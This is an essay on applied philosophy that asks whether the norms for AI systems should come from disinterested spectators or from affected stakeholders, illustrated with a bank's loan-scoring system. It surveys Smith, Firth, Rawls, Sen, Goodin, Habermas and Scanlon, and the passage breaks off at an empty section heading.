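# Disinterested Spectators and Affected Stakeholders as Sources of Norms for AI Behavior

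## Who counts as a spectator and who as a stakeholder in an AI decision

An AI system that scores people, gives advice or answers questions needs behavioral norms, which are standards for what it should and should not do. These can be written as rules or learned by a model from human judgments. Developers, regulators and researchers often look for norms through elicitation, which means drawing out people's judgments by methods such as surveys, paid ratings of answers or organized discussions. Some of the people they ask have no stake in the answer, while others will be affected by what the system does. Philosophers have defended both groups as judges, for quite different reasons.

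*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) describes a simple case in which a bank uses machine learning to score loan applicants. A learning algorithm finds how earlier applicants' income, age and home address correlate with their record of repaying on time. When a new applicant comes in, a teller enters the same kind of data, the system estimates the risk, and somebody in the back office decides whether to lend.

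Suppose the bank is unsure whether the system should use home addresses. Addresses may help predict repayment, but using them may also penalize people for living in a poor district. The bank could ask the applicants, its tellers and loan officers, who see the scoring errors, or its other customers, who may pay for bad loans through higher rates. It could also survey a thousand strangers online, which is probably easiest. These groups might give different answers.

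A spectator judges a decision but gains or loses nothing by it. A stakeholder is a person whose interests the decision affects, whether or not that person uses the AI system. A decision subject is a stakeholder about whom the system decides, such as a loan applicant, defendant, patient or job candidate. If a bank asks people about a system that scores loan applicants, only strangers to the bank come close to being spectators. The bank's tellers are stakeholders even though the system doesn't score them, because a system that takes over part of their work changes their jobs.

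The literature uses the term "decision subject" more loosely. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) describes a decision subject as a layperson affected by the outcomes of an automatic decision system, which is broad enough to include the applicant's children. Under the narrower definition, the children are stakeholders but not decision subjects, because the system decides about their parent.

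### The roles around one system

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), the source of Zednik's loan example, distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system. Four roles matter most for deciding whom to ask, and they only partly match those six. The operator, in this case the bank teller, gives the system its inputs and receives its outputs. The user, whom the paper calls an executor, acts on the outputs; in the bank this is the back-office employee. The decision subject is the person being assessed, in this case the loan applicant. A bystander does not run the system, use it or undergo its assessment, but still has something at stake. The applicant's children are bystanders, and so is a past borrower whose repayment history helped to train the model. The paper also lists the creators who build or own the system and the examiners who audit it.

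Other classifications define stakeholders differently. Value-sensitive design, an approach that starts from the values of the people around a technology, calls anyone who interacts with a system or its output a direct stakeholder and anyone else it affects an indirect one. An applicant who never uses the bank's software can therefore count as indirect, even though the refusal affects the applicant more than anyone else. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, defines passive stakeholders as people whom the system may substantially affect but who have no part in building or running it, such as decision subjects and local communities. People classed as "indirect" or "passive" may therefore still have a lot to lose.

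One person can hold several roles. In the analysis by Tomsett and colleagues, a driver who plans a route on a phone is operator, user and decision subject at once. When a judge consults a risk score before setting bail, the judge is operator and user, and the defendant is the decision subject. In medicine, the doctor acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, but the patient decides whether to accept it, and the researchers could not agree on which of the two was the executor. A bank teller who applies for a mortgage at her own branch is an easier case, but anyone who surveys "staff" and "applicants" as separate groups would still have to decide which group to put her in.

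Stakeholders also want different things, so deciding to ask them doesn't settle which of them to ask. A refused applicant may want to know exactly what would raise the score, while the lender may fear that an applicant who knows this will game the system. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that whether a system is aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with human intentions or values, depends on whom it is aligned for. A scoring system could openly pursue exactly the goal its owners set and still serve the bank at the applicants' expense.

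### Where human judgment enters

Human judgment enters an AI system through written rules, labels on training examples, ratings of outputs and design decisions. Different people may supply each of these.

Written rules are the easiest to see. The bank may forbid the system from using addresses. Developers of language models do something similar with Constitutional AI, a technique that trains a model on a list of principles in ordinary language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites as an advantage of the technique that the public can read and debate the list, whereas the many separate choices of paid crowdworkers are opaque.

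A label is the answer attached to a training example, from which the model learns what to predict. In Zednik's bank example, the label is the repayment record. Even this seemingly factual label depends on someone's decision that timely repayment is worth predicting. If the bank instead trained its model on its loan officers' past verdicts, every label would itself be a human judgment, including whatever the officers thought of the applicants.

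In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of shaping chatbots, people rate a model's answers by comparing them, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. The bank would have little use for this method in computing a risk score, but it might well use it for an assistant that explains refusals to customers. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks who supplies the demonstrations such a model learns from, and whose judgments determine which answers are preferable.

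Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that the technique used to get norms into a machine does not determine where those norms come from. A list of principles states norms explicitly and a set of ratings contains them implicitly, but either could come from philosophers or from everyone the system affects.

Design decisions are harder to spot because they rarely look like moral judgments. Zednik explains that developers choose a learned model's architecture, learning algorithm and training data, though they do not set the individual numerical values inside it. Tantalaki and colleagues trace biases to choices about data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. In one of their examples, a system is built to assist a person, but its owner later allows it to act alone. Raters cannot influence the first design decision, whether to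 build the system, because they compare outputs of a system that already exists. Tantalaki and colleagues also observe that there is less room for fundamental changes as development advances and resources are committed.

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the bank could not avoid these choices by having a system learn its values from how people behave. Somebody must still decide whose behavior goes into the data, and whether to leave out people who act in manifestly unethical ways. Gabriel adds that a record of what people do or believe does not settle what is right, because people can be mistaken. The same caution applies to every survey and rating exercise, whoever fills it in.

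### Four devices for an impartial judgment

Having no stake is one way to be impartial, but stakeholders can be impartial in some other ways. In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) classify the main proposals for how to judge impartially by whether the judge is affected by the decision (a first-person perspective) or is an outsider (a third-person perspective), and by whether the judge has all or only part of the relevant information.

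| | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Judge affected by the decision (first person) | Veil of ignorance | Ideal speech situation |
| Judge from outside (third person) | Impartial spectator | Ideal observer |

In John Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. A borrower who does not know whether she will be rich or poor, or which side of town she will live on, cannot design the lending rule to favor herself.

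In Jürgen Habermas's ideal speech situation, the people concerned work out the rule together in a discussion free of any constraint. Applicants and bankers would all know who they were and would have to persuade one another by argument alone.

Adam Smith's impartial spectator is an outsider who has nothing to gain but imagines, in detail and with feeling, what it is like to be in the other person's place. She judges an actual case once she has the facts, though, as a real person, she never has quite all of them.

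In 1952, Roderick Firth described the ideal observer as an outsider who knows everything, has no interests or passions in the matter, and is always logically consistent. Nobody meets that description, so no survey can include an ideal observer, but the description can still serve as a standard for judges.

The column for partial information covers two different kinds of ignorance. The veil deliberately hides who one is, while Smith's spectator lacks only what a real person has failed to find out, and would judge better for learning more. The economist James Konow has for this reason proposed the "quasi-spectator" as a workable stand-in, meaning a real third party who has no notable stake and is well, though not completely, informed. By that standard, the stranger in the bank's online survey looks less qualified than she did at first. She has no stake in the loan, but she can hardly be well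 informed after reading three sentences about an applicant, and nothing in the survey ensures that she tries to imagine the applicant's situation. The choice of device can also affect decisions, since the three that Aguiar and colleagues tested in a laboratory led people to divide money differently.

### Accuracy, right and acceptance

People who recommend asking spectators or stakeholders may be answering any of three questions: who judges more accurately, who has a right to decide, or whose agreement is needed for people to accept the system. People arguing about AI often switch between these questions without saying so.

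In a bank's lending decisions, knowledge, the right to a say and the power to override are easy to distinguish. A statistician with no connection to the lender may know better than anyone which variables predict default, but that knowledge does not entitle the statistician to decide how many sound borrowers the bank should turn away to avoid one bad loan. An applicant with seasonal work may be able to explain why a three-month gap in her income means nothing, so asking her could make the decision more accurate even if she had no right to a say. Loan officers who distrust the scores may override them, which gives the bank a reason to win the officers over but is not evidence that they are right.

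Environmental policy has longer experience with this confusion. *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, by Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues, shows that whom organizers invite depends on why they want participation. Organizers who want better decisions invite people with additional knowledge. Those who think affected people are entitled to influence invite everyone with a stake. Those who want a smooth rollout invite whoever could block the plan or is needed to carry it out. In 43 interviews with environmental professionals in 11 European countries, the dominant reasons were gaining acceptance and merely complying with legal requirements. Wesselink and colleagues note that when organizers seek acceptance, they open only the details of the policy for discussion, not its goals. A bank could consult in the same way, asking applicants how to word the refusal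 letter but not whether to score them.

The literature uses the word "instrumental" in different ways. Wesselink and colleagues use it mainly to describe reasons related to acceptance. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) uses it for the expectation of better outcomes, in contrast to the conviction that including people is simply right. Steingrüber and Baum draw a similar contrast, and they count among the moral reasons the worry that some people will gain illegitimate authority over others, or coerce them, through the norms built into an AI system.

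A judgment can be accurate only if there is a fact for it to match. There are facts about default rates, but there may be no such fact about whether a home address is a fair ground for refusing a loan. Steingrüber and Baum point out that it is awkward to defend a popular vote as the best way to find the correct norm while also defending it on the ground that nobody knows whether a correct norm exists. The questions of right and acceptance still arise even if there is no correct norm.

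### Degrees of being affected

The all-affected principle, the claim that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, is one answer to the question of right. Applying it requires a line between people who are affected and people who are not, and the loan case offers no obvious place to draw one. An applicant the bank refuses may lose a home. Another applicant gets the loan at a slightly higher rate. The first applicant's children change schools, a builder loses a commission, and the bank's other customers gain or lose a sum too small to notice. These people differ in how much they stand to lose and how likely they are to lose it, and no natural break separates the least affected from people with no stake at all.

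Definitions of "stakeholder" have not settled who counts as one. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, go back to Freeman, who introduced the concept into the study of organizations in 1984. His narrow definition covers those without whose support the organization would not exist, so it would leave out a refused applicant, whom the bank can do without. His wide definition covers anyone who can affect the organization's pursuit of its purpose or be affected by it, which includes nearly everybody. Ajmani and colleagues object that so loose a concept gives designers no principled reason to exclude even the owner of a for-profit prison from the design process, though they do not suggest inviting such people. The objection seems fair, because having an interest in a decision is different from having a claim to shape it.

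Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act sets a legal threshold for who counts as affected. It gives a person a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similarly significant degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission lists credit scoring for loans among the high-risk uses, and the obligations for such uses apply from 2 December 2027. Article 27 will then require a lender, before using a scoring system, to describe the categories of people and groups likely to be affected. The Act is much weaker on consulting them, since Recital 96 says only that deployers of high-risk systems "could involve" representatives of these groups, alongside independent experts and civil society organizations.

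A spectator can also become a stakeholder, since someone who answers a survey about AI decisions may later be subject to one. In 2025, 33 percent of American adults applied for credit, and lenders turned down a third of these applicants or approved them for less than they had requested (Federal Reserve, *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*, 2026, as reported in ABA Banking Journal, 2026). If the bank's thousand strangers were typical American adults, about 330 would have applied for credit within the year, and about 110 would have received less than they wanted or nothing. The figures cover every kind of credit and do not show how often an AI system was involved, but they make it hard to call the panel disinterested.

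Survey respondents who may one day apply for a loan can still be spectators of a particular case. If the survey describes one applicant, a stranger in another city, they gain or lose nothing by the verdict on her. But they have a stake in the general rule, because it may one day apply to them, and a developer who turns thousands of verdicts on single cases into a norm for a system is creating a general rule. To learn whether people answered as spectators or as stakeholders, a researcher also has to ask about their own borrowing.

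## Philosophical arguments for the disinterested judge

It is not obvious why the opinions of people who will never need a loan should carry any weight in judging a bank's scoring system. The best-known reason comes from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought that people see their own affairs out of proportion and can correct the error only by looking at those affairs as someone with no stake would.

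Smith compared the error to an effect of eyesight. From where he sat writing, an immense landscape of woods and mountains seemed only big enough to cover a small window. He could compare their real sizes only by imagining himself about equally far from both. In the same way, a small loss of one's own seems bigger than a stranger's ruin. To compare two people's interests fairly, one has to see them through the eyes of a third person with no particular connection to either.

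### How Smith's spectator reaches a verdict

Smith used "sympathy" for fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and anger as well as grief. Nobody can feel another person's pain directly, even if that person is a brother on the rack, so sympathy works through the imagination. An onlooker imagines being in the same situation, which produces a weaker version of the same feeling.

She then compares her own feeling with the applicant's. If imagining the bank refusing her a loan makes her about as angry as he is, she approves of his anger. If his anger is far stronger than any she can summon, she finds it excessive. For Smith, approving of someone's feeling is noticing that one shares it, so the spectator needs feelings of her own to compare with the applicant's. Carrasco (2010), in *Adam Smith's "Sympathetic Impartiality" and Universality*, argues that this procedure turns raw sentiments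 into moral ones and moves Smith's ethics from emotion toward practical reason.

The spectator also needs the facts, because sympathy depends more on a person's situation than on the emotion they show. In Smith's example, onlookers who do not know what provoked an enraged man cannot share his anger, but they can easily imagine the fear of the people he is shouting at, so they side against him. They would likewise side against an applicant who shouts at a bank teller until they learned why the bank turned him down. Smith therefore wants the spectator to adopt "the whole case of his companion with all its minutest incidents".

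Even then the spectator's feelings will fall short of the sufferer's, because she keeps remembering that she is safe. The sufferer knows this and badly wants sympathy, so he learns to lower his feelings to a level others can share. Smith expected their feelings to harmonize but never to match exactly. He treats one drawback of this lightly. If the proper strength of a complaint depends on how far onlookers can share the feeling behind it, people whose losses are hard to imagine will have to tone down complaints that were fully justified.

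### An ordinary bystander or an ideal one

The political theorist Michael Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, argues that Smith's spectator is usually just an ordinary person, not an imaginary figure of perfect fairness. He follows T. D. Campbell, who takes the term to mean, mostly, anyone who watches the conduct of people they have no special connection to and is affected by it no more than anybody else. There is nothing admirable about being in this position. Frazer calls it natural impartiality, in contrast to artificial impartiality, in which a person with a stake makes an effort to see the matter as if he had none. On this reading, a stranger who answers a survey about one applicant in another city may be a spectator in Smith's sense without trying.

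Smith's text also supports the more demanding reading. Smith wrote that real bystanders judge a person only in the first instance, and that the person can appeal from them to his own conscience, which Smith pictures as an impartial and well-informed spectator. Someone whose neighbors blame him for something he did not do can take comfort in what they would think if they knew the truth. The two readings fit together reasonably well if the standard starts with the judgments of ordinary onlookers and the imagined spectator corrects them for ignorance and bias, but a survey of onlookers would then collect only the uncorrected judgments.

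Roderick Firth's ideal observer leaves ordinary onlookers behind altogether. In full, the observer's traits are these:

| Trait | What it means |
|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every fact, past and future, apart from moral facts |
| Omnipercipient | Can imagine perfectly what every outcome would be like |
| Disinterested | Has no interest in one party's winning |
| Dispassionate | Feels no jealousy, personal hatred or similar emotion toward particular people |
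| Consistent | Reacts in the same way to the same case every time |
| Otherwise normal | Resembles an ordinary human being in all other respects |

Firth used the ideal observer to define moral words. To call the bank's use of home addresses right is to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. The approval makes the use right, as a parliament's vote makes a bill law, and is not just evidence that it is right. The observer's omniscience must therefore leave out moral facts, because the definition would be circular if the observer first had to know what was right. The definition also allows a whole society to be wrong, since even a unanimous public may lack facts or imagination that an ideal observer would have.

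Firth's standard is hard to use. He accepted that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe objects that it is unclear how human beings could find out what such a remote figure would approve of, or why its reactions should bind them. Frazer suspects that this is why hardly anyone has drawn concrete moral or political conclusions from Firth's theory. Smith's spectator is a less exacting standard, but people can adopt it.

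### The argument, step by step

The case for asking spectators does not depend on Firth's theory of meaning, or even on Smith's theory of sympathy. Its core is short:

1. Self-interest distorts people's judgment of decisions that affect them.
2. Spectators lack the relevant self-interest.
3. So, other things being equal, spectators judge such decisions better than stakeholders do.

To support the claim about distortion, Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on the uncertainty of life, and sleeps soundly. If he knew he would lose his little finger the next day, he would not sleep at all. Yet Smith was sure that no one would sacrifice a hundred million strangers to save the finger, because people consult their conscience when they have a choice to make. The example shows strong distortion in people's feelings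 but much less in their judgments about what it would be right to do. Economists have studied how much distortion remains in practice by having people divide money, both when they receive a share of it and when they don't.

Frazer grants that some stakeholders care a great deal about being fair, but points out that they still have interests of their own in the dispute, or there would be no dispute. Even saints devoted only to impartial principles could disagree about which principles were impartial, and each would then have a side. Frazer adds that the parties to a conflict are most impartial when their interests hardly clash, which is when impartiality matters least, whereas a spectator can stay detached however heated the conflict becomes.

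None of this shows that an interested judgment is false. A refused applicant has a motive to believe that the scoring rule is unfair, and the rule may well be unfair. Her motive is a reason to check her claim, and the bank's defense of the rule needs the same check because the bank has an interest too.

Spectators lack self-interest by definition, but Frazer thinks this is necessary, not sufficient, for complete natural impartiality. A parent who judges a fight between two children may have nothing personal to gain and still strongly favor one of them. A spectator may also like one side for no reason she could give. Frazer replies that such whims are usually weak and that outsiders can guard against them. For example, orchestras can audition players behind a curtain, and journals can hide authors' names from reviewers. The parties to a dispute cannot do anything similar because they cannot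 stop knowing who they are.

A survey about lending could likewise leave out the applicant's name and photograph. But hiding details is hard to reconcile with Smith's demand that the spectator consider the whole case. A respondent who does not know that the applicant is a recent immigrant cannot hold it against her, but also cannot see that her credit history is short because she arrived recently and says little about whether she pays her debts. Whoever writes the survey has to decide which facts would inform respondents and which would only prejudice them, and may be biased in deciding.

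Finding real spectators is also a practical problem. Frazer concedes that nobody can list all of a person's interests, and that each side in a dispute has a reason to pass off its friends as neutral. A bank that picked its own panel of outsiders, for example, could be suspected of choosing its friends.

The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "other things being equal", because other things seldom are equal. Freedom from self-interest is only one quality of a good judge, and people who have it may lack others. The man who slept through the ruin of China was a spectator with nothing at stake, and his reflections on the disaster were quite proper, but it hardly touched his feelings. By Firth's list, the stranger in the survey is closer to the ideal in being disinterested, but the applicant may be closer in knowing what a refusal is like, a point on which defenders of stakeholders rely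 heavily. The argument gives no way to weigh these qualities against each other.

Frazer makes a more modest proposal that avoids some of these difficulties: interested parties should consult spectators. Imagining an impartial view is hard, and it should be easier with an actual outsider to ask. He draws on a 2009 experiment in which Dan Gilbert and colleagues asked undergraduates to predict how much they would like a speed-dating partner. The students predicted better when they knew how an acquaintance had felt about that person than when they had an extensive personal profile. The experiment is weak support, because predicting one's own enjoyment is a different task from judging fairly, and in 2016 Frazer knew of no study that tested the idea on impartial judgment.

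### Rawls's objection and the veil of ignorance

Rawls (1999) raises an objection in *A Theory of Justice* that would hold even if a spectator were perfectly informed and attentive. If she feels every person's satisfactions and frustrations as if they were her own, she will approve most strongly of whatever produces the greatest total satisfaction, which is the principle of classical utilitarianism.

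An invented example shows the problem with adding up everyone's satisfactions. Imagined figures might have a lender's use of home addresses saving each of 10,000 customers $5 a year and costing each of 20 reliable borrowers from a poor district $2,000. The savings come to $50,000 and the losses to $40,000, so if a dollar matters equally to everyone, a spectator who adds up the satisfactions will approve of the rule. It would be sensible for a single person to give up $40,000 to get $50,000, but here the losses fall on 20 people and the savings go to 10,000 others. Rawls objects that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

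Rawls replaces the outside judge with the people who will live under the rules, who choose them from behind a veil of ignorance. They need no sympathy for one another. Each has definite interests and tries to protect them without knowing what they are, so the interests of separate people are not merged into a total. A chooser who might be one of the 20 borrowers has to ask whether she could accept the rule in that position.

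If she assumed she was equally likely to be any of the 10,020 people, she might accept the rule, since her chance of losing out would be about 0.2 percent and her average gain about a dollar. Rawls rules out this calculation by assuming that people behind the veil know too little about their society to assign probabilities. He also treats their choice as an agreement, which nobody can make in good faith unless they could live with the worst result. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and without them reasoning behind the veil tends to favor maximizing the average. Rawls also meant the device for the basic structure of a whole society, so applying it to one bank's lending policy extends it beyond his purpose.

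The objection is weaker against Smith than against the utilitarians. Rawls allows that an impartial spectator might approve of exactly the principles people would choose behind the veil. The objection applies only if the spectator merges everyone's desires into one system. Smith ruled that out when he wrote that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the poor man would gain far more than the rich man lost. Ben-Moshe likewise argues that Smith's spectator considers each person's interests from that person's own perspective and does not merge them. Researchers would have to test whether strangers in an online survey judge as Smith's spectator does or add up gains and losses across people.

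Rawls's second objection is that impartiality alone does not determine what a spectator would approve of. I think this is harder for defenders of spectators to answer than his first. Two people with no stake in the bank's decision may both be impartial and still disagree about whether a small saving for many can justify a large loss for a few.

### Judges from outside the community

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2009), in *Closed and Open Impartiality*, defends the outside judge on different grounds. Sen calls impartiality closed when a procedure is fair among the members of a group but considers only their judgments, and open when it also considers the judgments of outsiders. His main example of closed impartiality is Rawls's veil, because the people behind it all belong to the society whose rules they are choosing. He finds open impartiality in Smith. The danger of closed impartiality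 is that a group can be even-handed among its members and still share a prejudice that none of them notices.

Smith's own example, which Ben-Moshe discusses, is the killing of newborn children in ancient Greece, which long-standing custom had come to authorize. A smaller case could arise at the bank if everyone in town, including the people who live by the river, wrongly assumed that riverside families do not repay their debts. The veil of ignorance gives some protection, since anyone behind it might turn out to live by the river. But if the choosers bring the false belief with them as a general fact about the town, they may accept the penalty as accurate. An outsider who has never heard this about riverside families is more likely to ask for the repayment figures.

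Philosophers dispute both halves of Sen's contrast. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. In the sentence most often cited here, Smith writes of examining our conduct "as we imagine any other fair and impartial spectator would examine it", which requires us to imagine a spectator but not to bring in foreigners. *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* accepts that Sen's reading of Smith is somewhat unfaithful, and likens Sen's spectator to Smith's "man without", the actual onlooker, as opposed to the "man within", or conscience. The case for outsiders can survive this correction because it rests on what they might notice, not on Smith's authority.

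It can be hard to get a group to listen to impartial spectators. Smith observed that when two nations are at war, the only impartial spectators are neutral countries, which are too far away for either side to care what they think. He also observed that within a divided country, both parties despise the few people who keep an open mind. An outside panel could likewise be right about the riverside families without changing what the bank does.

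### The prejudices outsiders bring

A more serious difficulty is that outsiders also learned what to admire and despise from the people around them, and may replace the town's prejudices with their own. Smith gives an example, though he doesn't mean it as an objection. He says that mere poverty excites little compassion, and that people tend to despise a beggar but seldom fail to pity someone who has fallen from riches. A panel with these reactions would pity the bankrupt merchant who applies for a loan but not the cleaner who has always been poor, even if no member had a stake in either case.

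Ben-Moshe replies that a spectator can outgrow the society that formed her. On his account, she learns more about people whom her society does not treat as equals and imagines herself in their situation, which begins to change her sense of whose interests count. She then becomes able to imagine being one of them, with their outlook instead of her own, and finally comes to see their interests as equal to hers. His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who later became an abolitionist. In 1788 Newton published an essay that drew on his experience of living among Africans to contradict common claims about them, and asked readers to picture what the captives went through.

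The example supports only part of the case for disinterested judges. Newton was far from a disinterested spectator, because he had made his living from the slave trade. On Ben-Moshe's account, knowledge and sympathy changed his mind (his religious conversion may also have played a part), and he gained much of that knowledge first-hand. Someone with no connection to the trade would have known less about it.

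I think the best reply is that outsiders do not need to be free of prejudice, as long as their prejudices differ from the insiders'. When people from several places judge the same rule and one group disagrees with the rest, that group has a reason to reexamine its assumptions, even without assuming that the others are right. But if contempt for the poor is as widespread as Smith believed, panels from ten countries could agree with one another and all be unfair to the cleaner.

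### From the ideal observer to the survey respondent

An anonymous respondent to an online survey has no stake in the outcome, which is the easiest of the ideal judge's qualities to find. In every other respect she may be very far from Firth's observer and some way from Smith's spectator, especially if she is answering on a phone between other tasks.

Smith described something close to her state of mind. A stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and we hear that his father has just died. We approve of his grief, yet we may feel almost nothing, because we do not know him or are busy with other things and do not stop to imagine his situation. Our approval comes from a general rule, learned from experience, that such a loss causes such grief and that we would share it if we took the time.

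That shortcut is probably reliable when someone's parent has died, since nearly everyone understands the loss. It is much less reliable when a bank's computer marks people down for their address. A respondent who has never encountered anything similar has little experience to base her rule on, and the answer she gives in ten seconds may reflect only her opinion of banks.

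## Philosophical arguments for giving the affected a say

Philosophers give three different reasons for asking an applicant who was denied a loan about the bank's scoring rule. Some hold that she has a right to share in decisions that affect her. Others hold that the rule is wrong if nobody could justify it to her. Standpoint theorists, who study how social position shapes knowledge, hold that people in her position can learn things that outsiders miss. These claims often appear together, but the first requires giving her a share of power, the second requires good reasons for the rule, and the third requires only a serious hearing.

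### A right to take part

In *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), Fung and Gray trace the principle to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law that whatever touches everyone needs everyone's approval. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in 1970. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw almost at once that it could have strange results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much.

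In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) base the principle on personal autonomy, as many of its defenders do. On this view, people should be authors of their own lives, and when a decision has to be made collectively, they should at least be its co-authors.

In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody can say whom a decision affects until someone has made it. Suppose the bank must choose between a rule that penalizes riverside addresses and one that penalizes gaps in employment. If it picks addresses, the rule hurts riverside families and doesn't affect seasonal workers. Read literally, the principle would then mean that the seasonal workers never had a right to a say, although the bank came close to choosing a rule under which they would have lost their loans.

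Including everyone whom either rule would hurt is not enough, because somebody also chose those two options. The bank could have held a lottery among applicants or put its money into government bonds, and each of those choices would have affected other people. Goodin therefore extends the principle to everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. This means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*). Goodin admits that this is impractical, but his later paper *Democratically Binding* (2011) still defends a worldwide electorate as the ideal.

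Goodin argues that including too many people does no harm, because voters with no interest in the outcome will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, with a million unaffected people also voting, and objects that the million will vote on prejudice or on distaste for how others live. Even if the million did vote at random, one side would lead by more than a thousand votes about a third of the time. The thousand affected people could therefore vote unanimously and still lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would get its way only about 58 percent of the time.

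Lagerspetz also objects that theorists adopted the all-affected principle to draw the boundaries of an electorate, but on Goodin's reading there should ideally be no boundaries. Any workable electorate has to be smaller than the whole world, and the principle gives no way to choose the smaller group. A chatbot developer who resolves to consult "everyone affected" likewise has to choose a smaller group without help from the principle.

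One way to narrow the group is to ask whom a decision binds instead of whom it affects. Lagerspetz calls this the all-subjected principle and finds it in Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that women should be able to enter the legislature because the state could send them to the scaffold. The principle would include a defendant, whom a court can bind, but not a builder who loses a commission. It fits a bank's decisions about applicants less well, because the bank does not govern them.

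### A say in proportion to the stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey keep the idea of affected interests but propose replacing equal votes with power proportional to each person's stake in a decision. People barely affected by a decision then have barely any say in it, so a large electorate does less damage. Equal votes in a national election become a special case, suitable when citizens have roughly equal stakes.

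Angell and Huseby argue that equal respect requires giving people votes in proportion to their stakes. If a loan rule could make one family lose its home and cost everyone else a few cents, giving each person one vote lets many small interests outvote a large one. Angell and Huseby illustrate the point with three people and three proposals, each of which matters immensely to one person and is a slight nuisance to the other two. All three proposals fail by two to one under equal voting but pass under proportional voting, which gives each person more control over his or her own life.

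Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing, not by money, so the rich would not get the most votes just because they have the most money at stake. They also don't count strong feelings as a stake. Angell and Huseby add that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. A billionaire who might lose a fortune on one of many investments could therefore have a weaker claim than a few poor people who might lose the site their way of life depends on.

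Someone still has to measure the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that this requires a general theory of justice and has to be done again for every pair of options. People with something to gain have a motive to exaggerate their stakes, so measuring them seems to require a disinterested judge. But under the principle, a person with no stake gets no power, so the judge has no formal share in the decision and can influence it only by persuading those who do.

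Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that customers put real pressure on a company when they can easily leave, but they point out that leaving is often difficult and that the company learns little from it about what was wrong. Their point applies to a bank that claims it owes applicants no power because they can take their business elsewhere. An applicant may find that every local lender uses similar scores, and a defendant cannot switch to a court with better software.

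### A duty to justify

People who have no vote on a rule may still be owed a justification for it. Jürgen Habermas and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon both test a moral rule by asking whether it can be justified to everyone it affects.

Habermas (1998) holds in *Communicative Ethics* that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse, a joint discussion of what to do. They would have to accept the foreseeable effects of everyone following the norm, including the effects on each person's interests and values. The discussion must be free of coercion, as in his ideal speech situation, and open to anyone with something relevant to contribute. All participants must have an equal chance to speak, and they must be sincere.

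An applicant cannot defeat a norm under this test simply by rejecting it. Habermas holds that agreement rests on reasons the others can recognize as good, unlike a contract, in which each party asks only whether the deal serves him and can hold out for more. If an applicant with unpaid debts rejects the scoring rule because it will keep him from getting a loan, he has told the others about a consequence they should consider, but he has not yet shown that the rule is wrong. They would have a reason to change it if he explained that it counts debts his former wife ran up in his name.

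The test also asks what people *could* accept, from which Lagerspetz concludes that it gives nobody an actual right to assent or dissent and has no necessary connection to the all-affected principle. He is right about what makes a norm valid, but Habermas also denies that anyone can reliably apply the test alone. Kant assumed that a person could imagine being in everyone else's situation. Habermas thinks this works only where people's lives and interests are much alike, and that otherwise they have to hear from one another. Adam Smith's spectator relies on her own imagination, so Habermas would want her to hear from the applicants before she reached a verdict.

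In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, each person objects only on his or her own behalf, and Scanlon's test compares these objections one by one without adding them up. This reverses the utilitarian approval of the earlier rule, which saved 10,000 customers $5 each and cost 20 reliable borrowers $2,000 each. The test weighs a borrower's objection to losing $2,000 against a single customer's objection to losing $5, however many customers there are, so the borrower can reasonably reject the rule.

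The comparison can also go against the person who objects. If every alternative would burden someone else more heavily, a reasonable person withdraws the objection. A loan applicant who has often failed to repay would prefer the bank to ignore repayment records. If ignoring them would ruin the bank and cost a depositor her life savings, his objection to their use fails, even though their use hurts him.

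People can object to how a principle treats them as well as to what they lose under it. A person might accept losing a benefit by lottery but object to losing it because of her race. Riverside families could make this objection if the addresses the bank used served as a stand-in for race.

Scanlon's test also relies on generic reasons, which are the reasons people in a certain position commonly have, whatever a particular person happens to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets nothing from air travel. Nobody consulted him about the flight path over his farm, and debris from a plane kills him. His objection to flying looks reasonable. One reply is that Jeb also benefits from living in a society where everyone is free to pursue their own goals, so he has reason to oppose a ban on every activity that puts others at a small risk. Philosophers can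 weigh these reasons without speaking to Jeb, so Scanlon's test does not strictly require consulting the affected, though people who don't consult them may get their reasons wrong.

### What the affected can learn

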